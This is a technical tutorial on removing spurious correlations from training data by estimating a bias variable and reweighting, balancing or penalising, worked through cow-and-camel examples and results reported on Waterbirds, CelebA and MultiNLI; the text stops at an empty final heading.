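# Debiasing training data by modelling the bias variable, and why textures and backgrounds make it hard

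## Bias variables and the two ways to model them

Dataset bias is an association in the training data between the answer a model must learn and a cue that does not define that answer. Debiasing methods try to stop the model from relying on the cue. One family of methods estimates the cue for every training example, then reweights or removes examples until the cue and the answer are no longer associated.

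*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, an imagined photo collection in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these photos fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it could minimise its training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones.

That is a thought experiment, but it is based on real photographs of cows; the camels were added later. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top tag was "cow", with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". In the paper's experiments with wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations, a classifier got 19.1% of animal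 images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41.0% at new ones. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, so the background may not account for all of the difference.

The network relies on the grass because ordinary training minimises the average loss, a penalty for wrong answers, over the data as collected. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of them of cows, and 95% of each animal's photographs show it in its usual surroundings. A rule that uses only the colour of the ground gets 950 right. Using the animal's shape does better only on the other 50, which are a twentieth of the photographs in the average.

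The cue also has to be easy to learn. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, 99% of which had the usual colour for their digit. An ordinary network trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the network was trained to recognise the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading cue, accuracy was 99.97%. The association did harm only when the cue was easier to learn than the target. In the harmful case, the loss on images with the usual colour fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds the same imbalance into an artificial cow-and-camel problem by making the background features 100 times larger than the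 animal features.

### The terms

A model receives an input x and must learn to predict its label y. The signal is the part of the input that defines the label, such as the shape of a cow. The bias variable b is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but could change without changing the label.

This last condition comes from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example that a frog moved from a swamp to a desert is still a frog. The paper assumes that p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|s, b) p(s, b|x) ds db, where s is the signal and b is the cue, so everything the input reveals about the label passes through s and b. It also assumes that each value of b is as common at test time as in training and that only its pairing with the labels changes, so that frogs appear against the sky and birds in the swamp. A test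 set full of indoor scenes, when training had none, poses a different problem, and the new camera locations of Beery and colleagues are closer to that one.

A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of b, such as cows on sand. An example is bias-aligned if the cue points to its true label (a cow on grass) and bias-conflicting if the cue points to a different label (a cow on sand). Biased accuracy is measured on test data where the cue and label have the same association as in the training data, and unbiased accuracy is measured on test data where they are independent. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

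### The datasets

Bahng and colleagues built Biased MNIST, one of five datasets that recur in this literature, from a standard set of handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits has its own background colour. A training image gets its digit's colour with a set probability, and otherwise gets one of the other colours. When that probability was 99.9%, their ordinary network scored 100% biased accuracy and 10.4% unbiased accuracy, which is about the same as guessing at random.

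*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) created Waterbirds by placing photographed waterbirds and landbirds on pictures of water or land, mostly the matching one. CelebA contains celebrity portraits; the label is hair colour, blond or not, and the bias variable is gender. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its bias variable is whether a negation word such as "never" is present, which crowd workers used more often when writing contradictions. The common version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 object classes and no bias labels.

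Sagawa and colleagues measured what ordinary training did on the three datasets with known groups, using image and language networks that were standard in 2019:

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
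| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These networks classified at least 99.9% of training examples correctly, even in the worst group. So they had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, but what they learned did not generalize to new waterbirds on land.

Classifiers still fail in this way. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows a classifier mistaking a landbird in front of water for a waterbird, with a heat map of the image regions that influenced the decision. Waterbirds and CelebA are still used as benchmarks, though Waterbirds has weaknesses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, and reports that one earlier method, PDE, lost about 35% of its worst-group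 performance when the mix of species within the smallest group changed. Small differences between methods on Waterbirds probably deserve little weight.

Nobody has listed the groups in ImageNet, so there are no figures for each group. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) instead examines model errors, such as when a ski mask and a mountain lead a model to answer "ski" for an image without skis. It attributes up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects to such associations. The method counts only pairs of ImageNet classes that often appear together, so it misses cues that have no class of their own.

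### Who decides that a cue is a bias

The swap by Nam and colleagues also shows that whether an attribute is a bias depends on what the model is meant to predict. They used the same coloured digits in both experiments, but colour was the bias in one and the right answer in the other.

In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) treat this as a matter of definition, because the task is set by people and isn't contained in the data. In their limiting case, each shape in the training set always appears in its own colour. A model that uses colour and a model that uses shape both score 100% on this set, so it can't be used to determine which of them has learned the task.

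Deciding which correlations are spurious also takes judgement in natural datasets. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed researchers' grounds for calling a correlation spurious in 287 papers. Only 12 relied on the statistical definition, an association that is not causal. More papers objected that the correlation would not hold on new data (126), that it was irrelevant to the task (104), that using it would do harm (80), or that a human would not use it (53), and some gave several grounds. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds rests on such a judgement too, since its makers assumed that the background is irrelevant to telling the birds apart. A birdwatcher would use the lake as evidence, but it becomes a bias once someone decides that the model should recognise the bird itself.

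Arjovsky and colleagues offer a partial solution to this problem. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. We can identify grass as the unreliable cue because its link to cows varies between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not. Pooling the photographs destroys this evidence. But somebody has to choose the countries, and the method misses any unreliable cue whose link to the label is the same in all of them. Some stable links are also unacceptable to use, such as a link between gender and past hiring, which could hold in every country but which an employer must not use. So a person still has to choose b, with data that may be more or less helpful.

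### What a remedy needs to have in hand

Once someone has named the cue, the remedies differ in what else they presuppose, and Bahng and colleagues sort them on that basis.

Some debiasing methods need a way to separate the cue from the signal. If an algorithm could split a photograph into "cow" and "surroundings", the surroundings could be removed in both training and use, and the model could no longer depend on them. Bahng and colleagues call this approach ideal but often unrealistic.

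Other methods need a way to produce new examples with a chosen cue, that is, to sample from p(x|b). One can photograph cows on beaches until sand is no longer evidence against a cow. One can also generate examples, and researchers have restyled images, erased objects from them and, for language tasks, reworded sentences. Collecting is expensive when the combination is rare (Bahng and colleagues mention snowmobiles in the desert). Generated examples may look unrealistic, and they vary only the cues that the generator's builder thought of. Waterbirds was built with the same technique, but its makers chose the backgrounds to introduce a bias rather than remove one.

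The remaining remedies need a way to infer the cue b from the input x, written p(b|x). Sometimes the data include b, as when job applicants state their gender; otherwise a model has to predict it. Once b is known, one can penalise the main model whenever its output depends on b. In hiring, this would push towards equal rates of job offers for men and women. A weaker version penalises dependence on b only among examples with the same label, so that equally suitable men and women get offers at equal rates. One can instead reweight the training data, giving cows on sand more weight and cows on grass less.

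This last approach is appealing mainly because telling grass from sand is usually easier than generating a convincing image of a cow on a beach or separating a photograph into its causal factors. That advantage holds only if someone can specify the possible values of b.

### Bias predictor and bias-only model

Papers use "bias model" for two things. One is a bias predictor, which models p(b|x), the probability of each value of the cue given the input. For a Waterbirds picture, it might give 90% for a land background and 10% for water, without predicting the type of bird. Training one requires labels for b on at least some examples. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a well-known case, domain-adversarial training, in which an extra output of the network learns to predict the bias variable from the network's internal features, while the layers that compute those features learn to make that prediction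 fail.

A bias-only model predicts the label y from the cue b alone, so it models p(y|b). For Waterbirds, this model consists of four numbers, which *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) tabulates from the training set. On land backgrounds, 98.4% of the birds are landbirds and 1.6% are waterbirds; on water backgrounds, 14.8% are landbirds and 85.2% are waterbirds.

The two models can work in sequence. If the bias predictor gives 90% land and 10% water, the probability of a waterbird based on the cue alone is 0.9 × 0.016 + 0.1 × 0.852, or about 10%. The general formula is Σ_b p(y|b) p(b|x).

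A bias-only model can also work without a named cue, so nobody has to list the possible values of b or label them. In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture, the cue is any information in the question that helps predict the answer without the picture. A model that receives only the question "What color are the bananas?" will presumably answer "yellow", which is wrong when the bananas are green.

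On Biased MNIST the distinction hardly matters, because each colour belongs to one digit, so predicting the colour amounts to predicting the digit. This may be why the two are so easily confused. Bahng and colleagues require their biased models to approximate p(b|x), but then train them to predict y.

CelebA shows the difference better. In the same tabulation, 98.0% of the men and 75.8% of the women are not blond. A good bias predictor separates the two genders cleanly, while a bias-only model gives "not blond" as the most likely label for both. If every example whose label differs from the most likely one counts as bias-conflicting, then all the blond women are bias-conflicting, along with the blond men. Being a woman does raise the probability of "blond", from 14.9% in the whole training set to 24.2%, but doesn't make it the most likely label. Anyone who uses a bias model to list exceptions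 therefore has to decide whether the bias points to the most likely label or to the label whose probability it raises.

The larger difficulty is listing the values of the bias variable. A person can write down the few values of gender or background colour before labelling starts, but there is no agreed list of textures.

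## Turning a bias estimate into example weights

Suppose for now that such a list exists and that every training photograph is labelled with the correct value of b. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each photograph by a weight. The right weights make the training set match an imagined collection with the same proportions of each animal and each background, but with animals and backgrounds paired at random.

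In the imagined collection, label y and cue b occur together with probability p(y) p(b). In the real one, they occur together with probability p(y, b). The weight is the ratio of the two:

w(y, b) = p(y) p(b) / p(y, b) = p(y) / p(y|b) = p(b) / p(b|y)

The two shorter forms are equal because p(y, b) is both p(y|b) p(b) and p(b|y) p(y). The denominator p(y|b) is a bias-only model. It is large when the cue predicts the example's label, which makes the weight small. If the cue predicts another label, the weight is large.

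*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that these weights work. The training data follow p(x, y, b) = p(y|b) p(b) p(x|y, b). Multiplying by w replaces p(y|b) with p(y), which leaves p(y) p(b) p(x|y, b). Summing over x gives p(y) p(b), so the cue and the label become independent. The factor p(x|y, b) stays the same, so the weights change how much photographs of cows on sand count but not what cows on sand look like. The proof needs p(y|b) to be above zero, because weighting can't supply a combination of label and cue that has no photographs.

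### The cows and camels again

Half of the 1,000 photographs described earlier show cows and half show camels, with 95% of each animal on its usual background. A cow on grass gets the weight 0.5 / 0.95, which is the share of cows among all the photographs divided by their share among those with grass.

| Group | Photographs | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.526 | 250 |
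| Cows on sand | 25 | 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 | 250 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.526 | 250 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 | 250 |

Before weighting, a rule that used only the colour of the ground classified 950 photographs correctly. After weighting, the photographs it classifies correctly carry 500 of the 1,000 units of weight, so the rule does no better than a coin toss.

The four totals are equal only because the animals and the backgrounds are each split evenly, which is not the case in Waterbirds. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the Waterbirds group sizes, but it appears to swap the names of the two bird types and of the two backgrounds. With the names corrected, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 14.7, so together they count as 825 examples out of 4,795. Many papers instead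 use group balancing, which gives every group the same total, here 1,199. Both schemes make the cue and the label independent, but group balancing also changes how common each label and each background is.

### The price in variance

The 50 unusual photographs now carry half of the total weight, so their accidental features strongly affect training. If five of the 25 cows on sand happen to be lying down, those five photographs count as 50.

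Weighting makes the average loss less precise, and effective sample size measures by how much. It is (Σw)² / Σw², the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, assuming that the loss varies about as much in every group. Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10², or about 5,263. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 5,263, or about 190, so the 1,000 weighted photographs give an average about as precise as 190 photographs from a balanced collection would.

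The effective sample size falls steeply as the bias gets stronger. For an example like this one, with n photographs and a share r of them on the usual background, it is 4r(1 − r)n. With 1,000 photographs, it is about 40 at r = 99% and about 4 at r = 99.9%.

Group balancing can reduce the effective sample size much more than the weights w = p(y)/p(y|b) do. In MultiNLI, only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, yet group balancing gives these pairs half of the total weight. Based on the group sizes that Idrissi and colleagues list, this reduces the effective sample size from 206,175 to about 28,000, while w would reduce it only to about 191,000.

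Because of this cost, the exact weights are often not the best ones for a finite dataset, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue. They work out the trade-off for a linear regression on two groups that differ only in their baseline. Exact weights minimise the systematic error, equal weights minimise the variance, and the lowest expected error lies in between. The best share of the weight for the rare group is

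p* = (p_test + η p_train) / (1 + η)

where p_train and p_test are its shares of the training and test data. The term η grows with the noise and the number of features, and shrinks as the training set grows. Suppose the rare group makes up 5% of 1,000 training examples and half of the test data. With 50 features, and a noise variance equal to the squared difference between the groups, it should get about 27% of the weight instead of 50%.

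For neural networks, Holstege and colleagues used held-out data to search for the best group weights, retraining only the last layer. They tried this with five existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The new weights gave a statistically significant improvement (at the 10% level) in 12 of the 15 cases. Only five of the gains exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points.

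### Weights when the cue is uncertain

Usually b has to be estimated, and a bias predictor returns probabilities instead of a definite value. One option is a hard choice, which treats the most likely value of b as certain. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for every training example, however narrow the margin, and then uses the results to sort the examples into groups.

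A hard choice of background tends to lose the rare cases. Suppose ten photographs show cows on dimly lit ground, and each has a 90% probability of grass and a 10% probability of sand, given the image and the label. If these probabilities are right, about nine of the cows stand on grass and one on sand, so the correct weights add up to about 9 × 0.526 + 10, or 14.7. The hard choice puts all ten on grass, for a total of 5.3.

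A soft choice averages the weights over the possible values of b. Each photograph gets 0.9 × 0.526 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.47, so the ten add up to 14.7, the correct total. This doesn't identify which cow is on sand, but it keeps that cow's share of the weight in the total.

The soft weight is exact only if it uses the right probabilities:

w(x, y) = Σ_b w(y, b) p(b|x, y)

Multiplying this by p(x, y) gives Σ_b w(y, b) p(x, y, b), which is the probability of the pair (x, y) in the balanced collection. This is sufficient because the training loss depends only on such pairs. But the formula uses p(b|x, y), the probability of the cue given both the image and the label, whereas a bias predictor gives p(b|x). The two are equal only if the label adds no information about b once x is known. That holds if the image shows the ground clearly. It also holds if the image shows the animal clearly, because the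 label can then be inferred from the image.

When an image shows neither, the difference can be large. For example, a photograph of a cow that came out completely black gives no information about the ground, so p(b|x) is 50% for grass and 50% for sand. Averaging the weights with these probabilities ignores the label and gives the photograph a weight of 5.26, ten times that of an ordinary cow on grass. But 95% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, and using that figure gives 0.95 × 0.526 + 0.05 × 10, which is 1. That weight is appropriate because a black photograph has no visible cue to correct for.

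The label also matters if the bias predictor receives only part of the image. Suppose its input is a strip of ground and it assigns grass a probability of 90%. Knowing that the animal is a cow raises this to 99.4%, so the weight should be 0.58, not 1.47. If the strip's appearance depends on the animal only through the type of ground, the exact weight is p(y) / Σ_b p(y|b) p(b|strip). The denominator is the bias-only model's probability for the label, averaged over the types of ground using the bias predictor's probabilities. Here it is 0.86, and 0.5 / 0.86 is 0.58.

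### Weighting, resampling or deleting

The most direct way to apply the weights is to multiply each example's loss by its weight. Resampling instead draws examples for each training step with probability proportional to their weights, so a given image of a cow on sand is drawn 19 times as often as a given image of a cow on grass. Both methods produce the same updates to the network on average.

Another option is to delete examples until the groups balance. This would keep all 50 unusual photographs and a random 50 of the usual ones, discarding the other 900. By the variance calculation, deletion is the worst option, because it leaves 100 photographs while weighting leaves the equivalent of 190.

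Large neural networks can reverse this ranking. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, and once the loss on a photograph is close to zero, multiplying that loss by ten makes little difference. The network can then use the background for the 950 usual photographs and memorise the other 50. After deletion, the same strategy would require memorising half of the training set.

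In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on CelebA with weights that balanced the groups. The smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, but networks large enough to fit the training set perfectly had errors above 60%. In artificial data, larger models also did worse on the worst group when 90% of the examples were bias-aligned, but better when only half were. Deleting examples worked as well. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well, on average and on the worst group, as a small model trained on all of it.

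Careful tuning can close most of the gap between weighting and deletion. Idrissi and colleagues compared them on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% with resampling and 78.8% with deletion, but in a small artificial problem resampling worked only if training stopped at the right moment. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with deletion and 33 with resampling. They recommend trying deletion first, which seems sensible unless the smallest group has only a handful of examples.

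### Minimising the loss of the worst group

An estimate of b is also useful without any weights based on frequencies. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, uses b only to sort the examples into groups. It then minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min_θ max_g (average loss on group g)

where θ stands for the network's parameters. In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by an exponential function of the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. A rare group that is easy to classify can end up with little weight, and a common but difficult one with a lot. So Group DRO doesn't aim to make the cue and the label independent.

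Group DRO also fails when the network memorises the training data, because the training loss is then close to zero on every group, including the worst one. With standard settings on CelebA, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training.

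Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with equal sampling, which draws equally often from each group. Group DRO had the higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%). On MultiNLI it reached 77.7%, while equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. They suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group, which fits the large drop in effective sample size calculated above.

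The four-dataset comparison by Idrissi and colleagues makes this advantage look narrower. Group DRO averaged 80.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 78.8% for deletion and 73.5% for ordinary training. Group DRO's whole lead over deletion came from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, deletion averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%, which is not a meaningful difference.

Ordinary training did surprisingly well in this comparison, with a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA. This is probably partly because Idrissi and colleagues searched many training settings and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labels for b. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for deletion. So without labels for b in the validation data, the choice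 of settings can affect worst-group accuracy more than the choice between these methods.

Balancing did better than Group DRO in a more recent comparison. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, combined texts from two sources so that the label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed the ratio at test time. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 57% for both ordinary training and Group DRO, 64% when they repeated examples from small groups, and 65% when they deleted examples from large ones. The bias was fairly mild, though. By the formula above, exact weights would keep 64% of the effective sample size, compared with 19% for the cows and camels.

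Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested harsher conditions, with few images and a very strong bias. They compared several methods, including Group DRO and one that deletes examples to balance the groups and then retrains only the last layer. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than either. The most consistent of them expands the training set with counterfactual images, which are changed just enough to flip the network's decision. Delzer and Bender also found that their validation sets contained too few bias-conflicting examples for reliable tuning.

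### Penalising dependence on the cue

The other use of the estimate is to penalize any dependence between the model's output and b, as in the hiring example. If the training data are still biased, this would penalize correct answers. A perfect classifier of the cows and camels answers "cow" for 95% of the photographs with grass and 5% of those with sand. Forcing it to answer "cow" equally often on both backgrounds would make it misclassify at least 450 of the 1,000 photographs. The weaker version of the penalty, which compares only examples with the same label, avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues derive its condition for their setting. Reweighting the examples first also helps, because the photographs that a perfect classifier labels "cow" would then carry half of the weight on each background.

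Puli and colleagues reweight the data and then add a penalty, because weights alone don't always suffice. In a simplified version of their example, the label y and the cue b are numbers, and one of the measurements in x is y + b. In balanced data this sum rises with y, so a model will use it. If b later tends to equal −2y, the sum tends to equal −y, and the model's predictions fall as y rises. But x also contains y − b, and adding the two measurements cancels b. The penalty pushes the network towards such combinations by discouraging features for which also knowing b would help to predict y.

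Penalties have a mixed record. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, four methods that try to make the network's features similar across sources scored between 56% and 58%, about the same as ordinary training. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) had more success with a penalty on the squared distance between the average features of examples that share a label but differ in b, such as blond men and blond women. On CelebA, adding this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 43.9% to 54.6% for ordinary training and from 86.3% to 88.0% for Group DRO.

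The penalty made a bigger difference when Deng and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a new output layer to the original, biased data. With Group DRO's features, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for ordinary training. Adding the penalty raised it to 64.1%. A separate classifier could predict gender from the Group DRO features with 92.5% accuracy, and the penalty lowered this to 72.2%. Group DRO had apparently left the gender cue in the features, where a new output layer could use it again.

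## The assumptions that reweighting needs

The proof that the weights p(y)/p(y|b) work takes b as given, but somebody has to choose b and may overlook a cue. Suppose a fence appears in 80% of the cow photographs and 20% of the camel photographs, on grass and sand alike. Weights based on the ground leave those shares unchanged. After weighting, the ground no longer predicts the animal, but the fence is the best remaining shortcut, since a rule that uses only the fence still classifies 80% of the weighted data correctly.

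Medical images have the same problem. Puli and colleagues point out that departments of one hospital can use different scanners, and that the X-ray collections in their experiments don't record which scanner was used. Weights based on the hospital would not remove any association between scanner and disease within each hospital.

Weighting can also create an association. Suppose all 25 cows on sand come from one beach farm and stand behind its fence, and no other photograph contains a fence. These are only 5% of the cows, but after weighting they account for half of the total weight on cows, so a fence becomes a useful sign of a cow. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) analyse balancing with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. They find that in many cases balancing does not amount to removing only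 the unwanted dependency from the graph, and that it can interfere with other remedies such as penalties.

Once someone has named the right cue, either the training set has to record it or a bias predictor has to recover it from the input. Failing to recover the cue does harm only if the main model can detect it. If the cue leaves no trace in the input, the main model can't use it either. Scanner differences could easily be detected by the main model but missed by the bias predictor, since Puli and colleagues describe such factors as subtle in the image but easy for networks to learn.

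In the extreme case, the bias predictor gives grass and sand 50% each for every photograph. The probability of "cow" based on the cue is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Every photograph therefore gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, which is the same as ordinary training.

### Overlap

Overlap means that every label occurs with every value of b. Suppose that all 500 cows stand on grass and all 500 camels on sand. Then p(y|b) is 1 for every photograph in the collection, so every photograph gets the same weight, 0.5, and reweighting changes nothing. Cows on sand would need infinite weight, but the collection has no photographs of them. A network that recognises the animal and one that recognises the ground can both reach zero loss under any finite weights.

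If the classes share only some backgrounds, reweighting removes the bias only on those backgrounds. Suppose all 500 cows stand on grass, along with 25 of the 500 camels, and the other camels stand on sand. The weights are 0.525 for a cow, 10.5 for a camel on grass and 0.5 for a camel on sand. On grass, cows and camels now have a total weight of 262.5 each, so grass no longer predicts the class. Sand still does, because only camels stand on it, with a total weight of 237.5. The weights sum to 762.5 instead of 1,000 because there are no cows on sand to supply the other 237.5. A network trained with these weights could still mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

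Checking overlap is harder when b has many possible values. In some of their experiments, Puli and colleagues use the whole border of an image as the cue, and hardly any two images share a border. Their theory requires only that every border be possible with every label, so that p(b|y) is positive. Counting the images in each group can't confirm this, because most groups would contain one image or none. The weights then depend on how well a model can estimate p(y|b) from similar borders.

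Other remedies can sometimes work without overlap. Bahng and colleagues built an artificial problem with three classes and two input numbers, one for the signal and one for the cue, in which the training data were perfectly biased. An ordinary network scored 55% on unbiased test data. When they penalised dependence between a network's output and that of a model given only the cue, the network scored 89%. But they knew which input number was the cue, and the pixels of a photograph are not divided into signal and cue in this way.

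### What must stay the same, and what the cue must not be

Reweighting helps only if the distribution of images within each group, p(x|y, b), is the same in training and in use. If the training photographs of cows on sand show animals resting at noon, and users photograph herds walking at dusk, giving those training photographs a weight of 10 emphasises the wrong images. The Waterbirds test with a changed mix of species violated this assumption because the group kept its label and background but contained different birds.

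Puli and colleagues also assume that each label is as common in use as in training. If the new frequencies are known, one can easily relax this assumption by multiplying each example's weight by its label's new frequency divided by its old one. If cows make up 50% of the animals in training but 20% in use, every cow's weight is multiplied by 0.4 and every camel's by 1.6.

The cue must also not be part of what defines the label. Among horses and zebras, stripes nearly define "zebra". Treating them as the bias variable would leave almost no overlap, because hardly any zebras lack them. Texture is a less extreme case. Bahng and colleagues count a frog's skin pattern, which is a texture, as part of the signal, but they treat texture as the bias in their experiments on photographs. Making texture independent of the label would remove some of the evidence that the animal is a frog.

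The negation words in MultiNLI are a doubtful case too. "The man is not asleep" contradicts "The man is asleep", and deleting the "not" removes the contradiction. So this bias variable fails the requirement that changing the cue should not change the label, even if annotators overused negation.

### Features that mix the label and the cue

Correct weights can still produce a model that fails when the association changes, as in the simplified example with y + b and y − b. In the full version by Puli and colleagues, who call the cue b the nuisance, every quantity except the label also contains noise. The label y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the rest follows from it:

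b = a·y + noise (variance 0.5)

x₁ = y − b + noise (variance 1.5)

x₂ = y + b + noise (variance 0.5)

The number a sets the association between cue and label, and only a differs between training and use. Correct weights produce data with a = 0, where the best prediction of y from the two measurements is (6x₁ + 10x₂)/23. The second measurement has the larger coefficient because it is less noisy, so b does not cancel, and the prediction equals (16y + 4b)/23 plus noise.

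This works well while b is unrelated to y, and the mean squared error is 0.30. If a becomes −4, b is on average −4y, so the two terms cancel and the prediction contains no information about y. The error rises to 1.21, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting 0. When a is below −4, the prediction falls as y rises.

The sum x₁ + x₂ is safe because it equals 2y plus noise, with no b in it. Predicting y as one third of the sum gives an error of 0.33 whatever the value of a. In balanced data, relying on the sum raises the error by only 0.03.

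Puli and colleagues measure performance by the average log-probability that a model assigns to the true label. They report that the predictor from balanced data does worse than predicting from the label frequencies alone when a is below −1 or above 5. Their derivation treats the noise in x₁ and x₂ as independent, although both contain the noise in b. Correcting this moves the limits to about −2.1 and 5.6, but the predictor still does worse outside them.

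What makes the sum safe is a condition on the representation r(x), which is whatever the model computes from the input before it predicts the label. In the balanced data, also knowing b must not improve the prediction of y:

p(y | r(x), b) = p(y | r(x))

The sum meets this condition, but the pair of measurements does not, because anyone who knew b could subtract it from x₂ and get a better estimate of y.

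Puli and colleagues prove that, for any representation that meets the condition, the predictor learned from balanced data never does worse than the label frequencies alone, whatever the strength or direction of the new association. This is because the predictor depends only on p(y) and p(r(x)|y, b), which stay the same. The frequency of each value of b in the balanced data also makes no difference, as long as every value appears.

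That is a low bar, and the main theorem concerns the best representation. Suppose one representation meets the condition, and the others that meet it add nothing about the label once this representation and b are known. The theorem guarantees that this representation performs at least as well as the others under every association. Any representation that meets the condition and is equally informative about the label in the balanced data performs just as well. One can therefore look for a best representation in the balanced training data, without knowing what association will hold in use. In the paper's example of cow and penguin photographs, this representation is the animal cut out from its background.

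Puli and colleagues balance the data, then add a penalty that approximates the condition. They call the method nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD). In a simulation with a binary label, ordinary training scored 84% on data like the training set and 39% when the association was reversed. NuRD with reweighting scored 71% and 58% respectively. The best linear representation that meets the condition would have scored 62% on the reversed data.

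The theorem assumes exact distributions and an exact search. In practice, NuRD imposes a stricter condition, that the label and the representation together be independent of b. Puli and colleagues chose it because penalising only the original condition can leave training stuck at representations that reflect b but not y. However, the stricter condition can rule out the best representation. Suppose an animal's shape is easy to see in clear weather and invisible in fog. A good model should detect the fog so that it relies on the shape only in clear weather, but the stricter condition rules out any representation that reveals the fog. Similarly, in the paper's counterexample, a feature matches the label 90% of the time when b is negative and half the time otherwise.

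### Dividing out a bias-only model

Another family of methods removes the bias-only model's prediction from the full prediction, and needs a different assumption. Among examples with the same label, the signal s and the cue b must be independent. Knowing that a cow stands on sand must then reveal nothing about what the cow looks like. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, give the formula that follows, which they credit to earlier papers:

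p(y|x) ∝ p(y|s) p(y|b) / p(y)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the labels are equally common, dividing p(y|x) by p(y|b) and rescaling leaves p(y|s), the prediction from the signal alone.

In an example photograph, the animal's shape gives a probability of 80% for "cow", or odds of 4 to 1, and the grass gives 95%, or 19 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 76 to 1, or about 98.7%. Dividing by the 19 to 1 from the grass returns the 4 to 1 from the shape. In training, one common version multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of the bias-only model, rescales the products and fits them to the labels, so the main model only has to supply what the cue can't explain.

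The assumption fails if cows on sand look different from cows on grass. Suppose 80% of the cows on sand belong to a breed with a hump, no cow on grass has one, and every camel does. The model sees only the ground and whether there is a hump. After division, the ground still affects the answer, because an animal with a hump has a 44% probability of being a cow if it stands on sand and 0% if it stands on grass.

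Weighting would give the same 44% and 0%. Xiong and colleagues show that weighting by 1/p(y|b) and dividing out the bias-only model have the same ideal solution. For weighting, this solution is the best predictor for balanced data, whether or not the independence assumption holds. Interpreting it as a prediction from the signal alone requires the assumption. That interpretation fails in the example with x₁ and x₂ because both measurements mix the label with the cue.

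### Finding the bias from the training data alone

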